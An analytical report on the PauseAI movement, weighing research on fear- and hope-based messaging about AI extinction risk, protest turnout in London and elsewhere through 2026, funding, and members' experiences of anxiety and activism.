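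The fear article raised people's estimate of the existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of those who read the fear article chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share choosing 1 was a third of that in the control group. Readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect.

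Roniger also asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI in the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's, with no statistically significant differences between them. Average support was highest among readers of the hope article, apparently because they thought regulation would work better and trusted the article more. Feeling hopeful did not explain their support. Support for regulation was associated with fear rather than hope.

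Roniger also asked people whether they supported a six-month pause on some AI development, after giving them a short overview of the arguments. The fear article raised support most. People who felt more afraid were more likely to back the pause, as were older people and women, while people who felt more hopeful were less likely to. The fear and hope articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would read up on the risks or start a conversation about them. Roniger reports no such increase for the mixed article, whose movement from fear to hope is the most similar to PauseAI's.

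The experiment showed that hope can weaken support for a pause if speakers choose the wrong thing to be hopeful about. The hope article described work already under way to make AI safe, and a reader could reasonably conclude that a pause was less necessary. PauseAI also tells its members to inspire hope, but its hope depends on the listener doing something. The experiment did not test that message, because none of the articles told readers that AI companies would go ahead unless people like them stepped in, and that stepping in could succeed.

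Roniger asks readers to treat the results with caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses and Roniger struggled to choose the right statistics. The study used only one article for each emotion, and Roniger acknowledges that the articles also differed in other ways. Although the articles were assigned at random, how hopeful people felt afterwards was not. People who already doubted the danger may have felt more hopeful and also seen less need for a pause, in which case the hope itself had no effect on their support for one.

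Other experiments suggest that belief in the danger is fairly easy to shift for a short time. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* tested stories about harm from AI on 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Every story raised concern, and stories about identifiable victims raised it more than stories about statistics because readers found them more vivid. This supports PauseAI's advice to make the risk personal. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, and 56% became more supportive of federal regulation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk on 11 March, before and after the talk, about how large the risk was, how confident they felt and how much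 priority it deserved. People who attend such a talk are not typical of the public, and the survey did not compare a hopeful version of the talk with a bleak one.

### Extinction against jobs and children

A person can believe that AI might end humanity and still care more about something else. Researchers use "salience" to mean how important people consider an issue compared with others. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that public opinion influences policy only when an issue is salient. When salience is low, politicians can ignore what voters tell pollsters, and lobbyists and officials settle the outcome.

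Trippenbach works at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public over AI. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, and in various polls around 60% say, when asked, that they worry about losing control of AI. The majorities for a pause are therefore real, but their support is probably not strongly held. The survey also predates the political events of autumn 2026, so the public may now give AI more importance.

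In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested which theme would most motivate people to act. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each of 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and respondents picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

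This method, known as maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly by forcing them to choose, but it produces only relative scores. People have to pick a best and a worst message even if all 18 would send them into the street, or none would. The test shows that Americans preferred messages about jobs to messages about extinction. It can't show that messages about extinction would fail to mobilise anyone, which is what Trippenbach and colleagues conclude. Nor did it compare the same warning about extinction with and without a way to stop it, so the result doesn't bear on whether PauseAI is right to combine such warnings with hope.

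Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weak results for extinction messages partly by terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive. They admit that they have no direct evidence that this happens with AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several predictions from the same theory and found no support for them, since messages that used the word "death" were not significantly less effective. However, those participants had agreed to read what the researchers gave them and could not scroll past it. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people underestimate exponential growth and that an AI takeover resembles nothing in their own lives. The second explanation fits WordDisk's *People fear AI taking jobs more than AI threatening humanity*, which reports on a University of Zurich study in which respondents worried much more about present risks than about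 future catastrophes.

### Where to begin

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners start with jobs and children. They hope that anger over a narrow harm, such as a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability laws, which governments could later extend to catastrophic risks. They compare this to the way worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. They concede that the strategy might stall at age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without addressing the larger danger. Another weakness is that people in their focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

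A former PauseAI worker once believed that people who joined for any reason would later come to worry about extinction, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The worker gave up this view after about a year at the federation. When the organisers of a Facebook group of some 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art shared PauseAI's material, nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The worker now thinks that PauseAI should put extinction at the front of everything it does, and that protests about smaller issues should lead back to it.

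No online survey can supply this kind of experience from inside the movement, but the experience is narrow. Artists angry about copyright may respond differently from parents worried about their children, and copyright was not among the six themes in the Seismic test. The appeal in one Facebook group could have failed for many reasons. PauseAI has since campaigned on jobs itself, so the federation has not settled the question in the worker's favour.

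The two sides are also partly measuring different things. Trippenbach and colleagues want to make AI more salient to millions of voters, so the average person's preferences matter. A protest movement needs a few thousand people who will give up their weekends, and it can recruit them with a message that doesn't move most listeners. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that early warnings of mortal danger led them and others in AI safety to act, but suggest that such people are unusual. The most striking effect of Roniger's fear article was that the share of people who rated the risk as high as possible rose more than fourfold. Nobody has tested whether those people are the ones who later join a movement.

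### Evidence from the climate movement

Climate campaigners have argued about doom and hope for longer than AI campaigners, and researchers have tested climate messages on a far larger scale. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One intervention, which used "doom and gloom" to arouse negative emotions, raised people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any of the others. But it reduced support for climate policy among people whose belief in climate change was initially low or middling.

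At the end of the survey, participants could also work through up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page. People who had seen the gloomy message completed fewer pages than the control group. This may be evidence of the helplessness that PauseAI worries about. A more mundane explanation is that the gloomy message was among the interventions that took longest, so people had less patience left. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five interventions increased tree planting, but the gloomy message was not one of them.

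A separate intervention told people that collective action works, which is closer to PauseAI's message that AI can still be stopped. It strengthened belief in climate change, even among people who started out sceptical, which gives some support to Meindertsma's hunch that a remedy makes a warning easier to believe. The intervention also raised support for climate policy among people whose belief was already moderate or strong, but had little effect on sceptics' support. These effects were small. The best intervention for belief added 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the best for policy support, writing a letter to a child to read in the future, added 2.6.

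These results do not transfer directly to PauseAI. Participants' average belief in climate change was about 86 out of 100, so most already accepted the problem. Far fewer people are convinced that AI could cause extinction, and the gloomy message reduced support for climate policy among people who were less convinced of climate change. Roniger found the opposite for AI, where fear raised support for a pause in a general sample. Climate policies such as carbon taxes cost people money and have divided political parties for decades, and a pause on AI may not yet provoke the same resistance. Planting trees through an online chore is also a poor measure of willingness to protest. Vlasceanu and colleagues gave each person only one intervention, so nobody received a gloomy message together with a promise of collective success.

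Castiglione, Brick and colleagues (2026) came closer to that combination in *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators*. They ran a six-week course for university students in Amsterdam, with three hours of class a week. It covered the causes and effects of climate change, then successful campaigns, practical planning and meetings with activists. Compared with a control group of 27, the 31 students who took the course became more emotionally engaged and more convinced that their group could have an effect. In daily reports on their phones, they also recorded more lobbying, activism, marches and petitions. Belief that change can start at the grassroots and spread upwards predicted the rise in activism. Students said past successes particularly motivated them, including the movement to save the ozone layer, one of PauseAI's favourite precedents.

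Three months later, the extra activism had faded but the belief in collective efficacy had not. By then it was the summer holidays and the group had split up, and participants said they had lost momentum. The study is also weak, because the researchers could not assign students at random and more than half of the 130 they recruited dropped out or gave too little data. All the students already believed in climate change, and 18 hours of teaching is far more than a speech or a web page offers. If the result carries over to AI, it suggests that PauseAI's local groups matter more than its slogans, since a sense of efficacy alone did not keep people active.

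It is harder to tell whether taking action makes frightened people feel better. Castiglione and colleagues designed their course to increase action, not to treat anxiety, though they monitored climate anxiety in case the course caused undue distress. They asked students how strongly they felt emotions such as fear, guilt and sadness about the climate, and this emotional engagement rose during the same weeks as the students' activism. The students seem to have become more active without becoming calmer. An activist who reports feeling calmer may have been less anxious to begin with, or may have benefited from new friends. Separating these explanations would require randomly assigning anxious people to join a campaign or wait.

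## What the protests and members' accounts show

PauseAI's first protest, in Brussels in May 2023, drew only a handful of people, according to da Rui and Fournes. Joseph Miller, now director of PauseAI UK, told Foot (*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, 2026) that the first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office, drew only him and the fellow campaigner who organised it.

### Turnout from 2023 to 2026

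In the early days, organisers held small protests in many places at once. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* announced events in seven places in six countries for 21 October 2023. PauseAI lists among its milestones a protest at the British AI summit that November, a gathering outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco in February 2024, and protests in thirteen countries that May, but gives no attendance figures for any of them. PauseAI US registered as a separate corporation a month before the San Francisco gathering, so it may deserve some of the credit.

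The largest protests since then have been in London. In June 2025 PauseAI protested outside DeepMind's office, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. PauseAI called the protest its biggest yet. A few dozen people came, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. On 28 February 2026 PauseAI UK marched past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google with Pull the Plug, a new British group that campaigns mostly on the harm AI already does. Transformer estimated the crowd at about 300 at its peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 people over the day.

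In September the heads of the big AI companies warned that AI was moving too fast. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street on 15 September, and Foot wrote that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days. PauseAI also held a rally in Berlin after the company heads' warning. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) called it one of the first of its kind in Germany, under a headline about why worry over AI leads so few people to protest. On 21 November PauseAI UK marched to Downing Street with about 1,000 people, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* and Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026).

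Before the autumn, PauseAI UK estimated that attendance at its protests doubled roughly every seven months. An increase from 300 to 1,000 in just under nine months means attendance doubled about every five months. Miller told Foot that growth had been steady for three years and that "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". The news changed that week while PauseAI's message stayed the same, so the turnout is weak evidence about whether adding hope to the warning draws more people than the warning alone.

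Far more people signed up than marched. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the November march drew at most one person for every twenty who had signed up. Many of those who signed up probably lived too far from London to come, but the gap fits the finding that frightening messages work better for actions people take once.

At the protests, people voiced both PauseAI's warning and its message that AI can still be stopped. Outside Downing Street, Miller said that a 10% chance of extinction was "somewhat optimistic" without a pause, but added that he did not expect extinction, because people would realise the danger and stop. In November a marcher told reporters that AI models were getting out of control, and compared a ban on superintelligence to PauseAI's favourite precedent, the ban on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

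### What PauseAI wants from a protest

Da Rui and Fournes describe protests as a way to show politicians how many voters care and how serious they are. They say that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI at its Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. They want protests to look mainstream and offer a solution, and they leave defiance of the establishment to other groups.

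Protests also provide photographs for news coverage. Da Rui and Fournes report that the BBC and MIT Technology Review covered the February march, and that newspapers including the Wall Street Journal and the Guardian illustrated articles about public concern with photographs of placards demanding a pause. These photographs show readers that some people want a pause, whatever the article is about.

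Recruitment depends less on the spectacle. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of volunteers for Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising, and much less in the strength of their conviction. If the same holds for AI, a speech about extinction and hope may persuade someone that the cause is right, but a friend who is going will do more to get them to a protest. The October 2023 protests gave worried people company as well as something to do. The announcement promised camaraderie and drinks afterwards, and said that it "feels great" to join in.

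It is hard to find a decision that a protest changed. The best candidate followed the June 2025 protest at DeepMind. That August, PauseAI UK published an open letter about the same broken commitments, signed by about 60 British politicians. A couple of months later, Google gave the government's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 3 Pro before release, which it had not done with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Da Rui and Fournes note the timing but do not say the letter caused the change, and Google may have had other reasons. On the day of the September protest, Louise Haigh, the British prime minister's deputy, credited the industry rather than the protesters when she said the government must "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of developing AI.

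### The London march of February 2026

After the February march, participants sat at tables in a church to discuss their fears and what to do about them. Da Rui and Fournes write that people who had come because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". This would be valuable evidence for PauseAI, since it would mean that people worried about jobs or art can come to support a pause by talking with others.

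An attendee disputes it in the comments under their appeal. About eight people sat at each table, shared their concerns and chose someone to list them. Another person then combined the lists into a longer one. The attendee saw no convergence and doubted that anyone had changed their mind. Extinction was on several lists because people who already believed in it had brought it up. The organisers had agreed before the march began to demand a pause.

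Another marcher, a first-time protester, gives a similar account on a personal blog. At this marcher's table, three people were mostly worried about extinction and three about other things. Another table reported that everyone there could agree that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp.

The press release that PauseAI (2026) issued on the day of the march supports the attendee's account of the order of events. It says the march was meant to get the heads of AI companies to back a pause publicly. Someone may still have been persuaded to support a pause at a table that neither writer heard, but since the march called for a pause from the start, that demand is poor evidence that people reached the idea independently.

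The groups also differed on what they were marching for. The sign-up page for Pull the Plug's *March Against The Machines* called on the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) matched the march to the climate group's own three demands: tell the truth, act now and decide together. Outside DeepMind, before the assembly, Fournes told the crowd that they had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down", which many more people can agree to than a worldwide halt.

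The attendee also complained that a PauseAI representative gave a speech without mentioning extinction. Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders did speak of existential risk, but that an early speech by Irina Tavera, the federation's organising director, emphasised autonomous weapons. The attendee may have meant that speech, in which case both accounts are right. The blogger heard only a few references to extinction and found most speeches to be generic left-wing attacks on big technology companies. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, sayyesdono made the opposite complaint, that the speakers used too much "doomer" talk and made AI sound more powerful than it is.

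PauseAI's rule against tactical self-censorship doesn't require every speech to mention extinction. A speech on weapons breaks the rule only if the speaker left extinction out to please the audience or the partners, and nobody outside PauseAI knows whether that happened. PauseAI was open with journalists, since its press release quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell saying that most experts put the chance of extinction from superintelligence between 10 and 50%. The attendee had also noticed PauseAI campaigns to reach British MPs that did not mention existential risk. This is more troubling, since PauseAI adopted its rule precisely because politicians rarely hear how worried campaigners are. A volunteer who helped found PauseAI Australia had written in the same comments that the chapter tries to bring every conversation with politicians and journalists back to extinction. The attendee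 welcomed this and suggested that the Australians advise the British.

Working with other groups can also put off some protesters. Before the march, Miller wrote in *Joseph Miller's quick takes* that most people in AI safety favour broad coalitions "in theory". The blogger, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone but otherwise likes AI, might go to another PauseAI protest but probably not to one held jointly with a group they dislike. In late autumn the partners marched separately. Mills reports that Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug brought hundreds of people to Downing Street on 5 December, two weeks after PauseAI UK's march.

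### Jobs as a way in

In the campaign "AI is not just coming for your job", PauseAI chapters start with fear of unemployment and move on to catastrophic and existential risk, hoping that people who come because of the first will stay because of the second. By saying "not just", PauseAI warns people that something worse is coming, which makes the campaign more candid than one that mentioned only jobs and hoped people would work out the rest.

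The French chapter was the most active in the campaign. Da Rui and Fournes list a public survey that Le Monde reported on, an opinion piece in Le Nouvel Obs, simultaneous demonstrations in three cities, six partner organisations, more than 70 personal testimonies and an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers. That is a lot of activity for a volunteer movement, but the campaign aimed to move people from one worry to another, and none of these figures shows how many people made that shift.

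The Australian volunteer guesses that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances about AI. Present harms evidently do bring people in, although the former PauseAI worker failed to recruit artists. It is not known what these members believe after a year, and the volunteer calls the danger of PauseAI becoming a general anti-AI group "a real one".

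### Money and growth

When Da Rui and Fournes published their appeal to funders around June 2026, PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and had more than 15 national groups. About 200 people a month applied to volunteer, and newcomers were arriving faster than the federation as a whole could take them in. Its first coordinated campaign, on the AI summit in India, involved twelve chapters and produced thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. The French chapter had more than a hundred paying members and could support itself.

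The federation had money only until October. Da Rui and Fournes asked for $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, or $3.5 million to expand in every area. Even the lowest figure is more than PauseAI had spent in an average year, because it now employs a professional team. Fournes was at least 80% confident that ten times the resources would lead to a large and effective movement within two years.

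It is unclear whether the federation closed the gap. The November march shows that PauseAI UK was still active after the deadline, but national chapters now have to raise their own money, so the march is weak evidence about the federation's finances. PauseAI UK had faced its own funding problem sooner. It needed about £100,000 a year, the federation could fund it only until the end of June, and an early appeal had raised about £5,000 from individuals.

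### Why supporters of a slowdown keep their distance

A commenter who works with the French safety group CeSIA, and who thinks PauseAI is well worth funding, suggested that PauseAI's main weakness might be a poor reputation. The commenter wrote that people agree AI should slow down but seem not to want to be associated with PauseAI. The Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI, and the commenter recalled that the lobbying group ControlAI has 100,000 newsletter subscribers.

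Fournes replied that this confuses reputation with reach. The institute spent $17 million in 2024, at least 85 times what PauseAI spent in an average year, and ControlAI's budget is about ten times PauseAI's. The institute spent its money on much besides one statement, but a gap that large could easily explain a difference in signatures. Fournes also conceded that scientists such as Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI to protect their position in the middle, which the funding gap doesn't explain.

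Other organisations don't seem to shun PauseAI. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) shows the name Pause AI beside the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and several trade unions, though it does not specify which PauseAI. But the demand to stop AI can evidently spread without PauseAI's name on it. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners for a large American walkout on 20 October, including National Nurses United and the Women's March, but neither PauseAI organisation. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported a rally outside OpenAI that day.

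The federation and PauseAI US are separate, but few outsiders will know this, and their shared name causes trouble. One commenter, a frequent target of Elmore's criticism on social media, would not give anything to the federation while it shares a name with PauseAI US. Another, who had read the same posts, thought it was probably useful for someone to tell people at AI companies that their work is wrong.

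### What members say it does to them

The most detailed account comes from a volunteer who founded a local group in Phoenix, Arizona, and has worked with both the federation and PauseAI US. For about a year from March 2023, the volunteer grew increasingly anxious, donated money and helped online, but avoided doing anything that frightened them. After breaking down sobbing in the shower one evening, they decided to do whatever seemed most useful. They began by handing out flyers and were terrified of being mocked, but almost everyone was nice. They later met state representative Stacey Travers, who drafted a bill on AI safety transparency after one meeting.

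The organiser now tells every volunteer that "action is the antidote to anxiety", but this is only partly true of the organiser. They are anxious when they act and depressed when they don't, although the anxiety is now about talking to people and preparing presentations rather than the end of the world. They also tell volunteers to use ordinary mental health care, and to put recovery first in a crisis. The organiser still thinks it more likely than not that everyone will die soon, but can be hopeful without believing the movement will probably win, because they have something to do that might improve the odds.

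A software developer found hope more directly. In January 2026 he watched a recorded talk from PauseAI's first conference, which convinced him to do something and, he writes, "gave me hope". He joined the online community and the next month went to the conference in Brussels, where for the first time he met people in person who shared his concern. In March he quit his job to volunteer full time. He says it was the meeting in Brussels that pretty much convinced him he could make a difference, much as McAdam's study would suggest.

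Benjamin Schmidt, who leads PauseAI Germany with a colleague, gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics. He told Walsroder Zeitung that he once assumed nobody would be foolish enough to build a computer they couldn't control, and that if somebody did, others would deal with it. PauseAI's instruction to make individuals feel responsible targets this assumption.

Activism does not calm everyone. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a student who put her astrophysics degree on hold because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. She has handed out leaflets, given talks and helped organise an emergency protest, and she believes there is still time to change course. She also cries about the threat a few times a week. Her activism may be easing this distress or adding to it.

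All these accounts come from people who stayed. Somebody who joined, felt worse and left has little reason to comment under a fundraising appeal, and a journalist looking for activists will not meet them. There is also no similar group of worried people who never joined to compare the members with.

One critic from outside the movement, a biomedical graduate who had read about AI risk almost constantly since the 2023 open letter, wrote that an audience can take only so many dire warnings and picket lines. The graduate said that some people spiral into severe depression and anxiety, as had happened to them many times, and that others dismiss the campaign as another naive, failed dream. A PauseAI volunteer answered that people could personally do many things, and recommended PauseAI's page of actions. The graduate replied that this slightly missed the point, because the protests and appeals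 themselves were tiring. They wanted news of victories, without false hope.

The volunteer had given the answer that PauseAI prescribes, and it did not help this reader. PauseAI had no figures on participation until it introduced its emailing tool in early 2026, but it is well placed to find out how common this reaction is. It could ask each month's 200 applicants how anxious and how hopeful they feel, and ask them again six months later, including those who have left.
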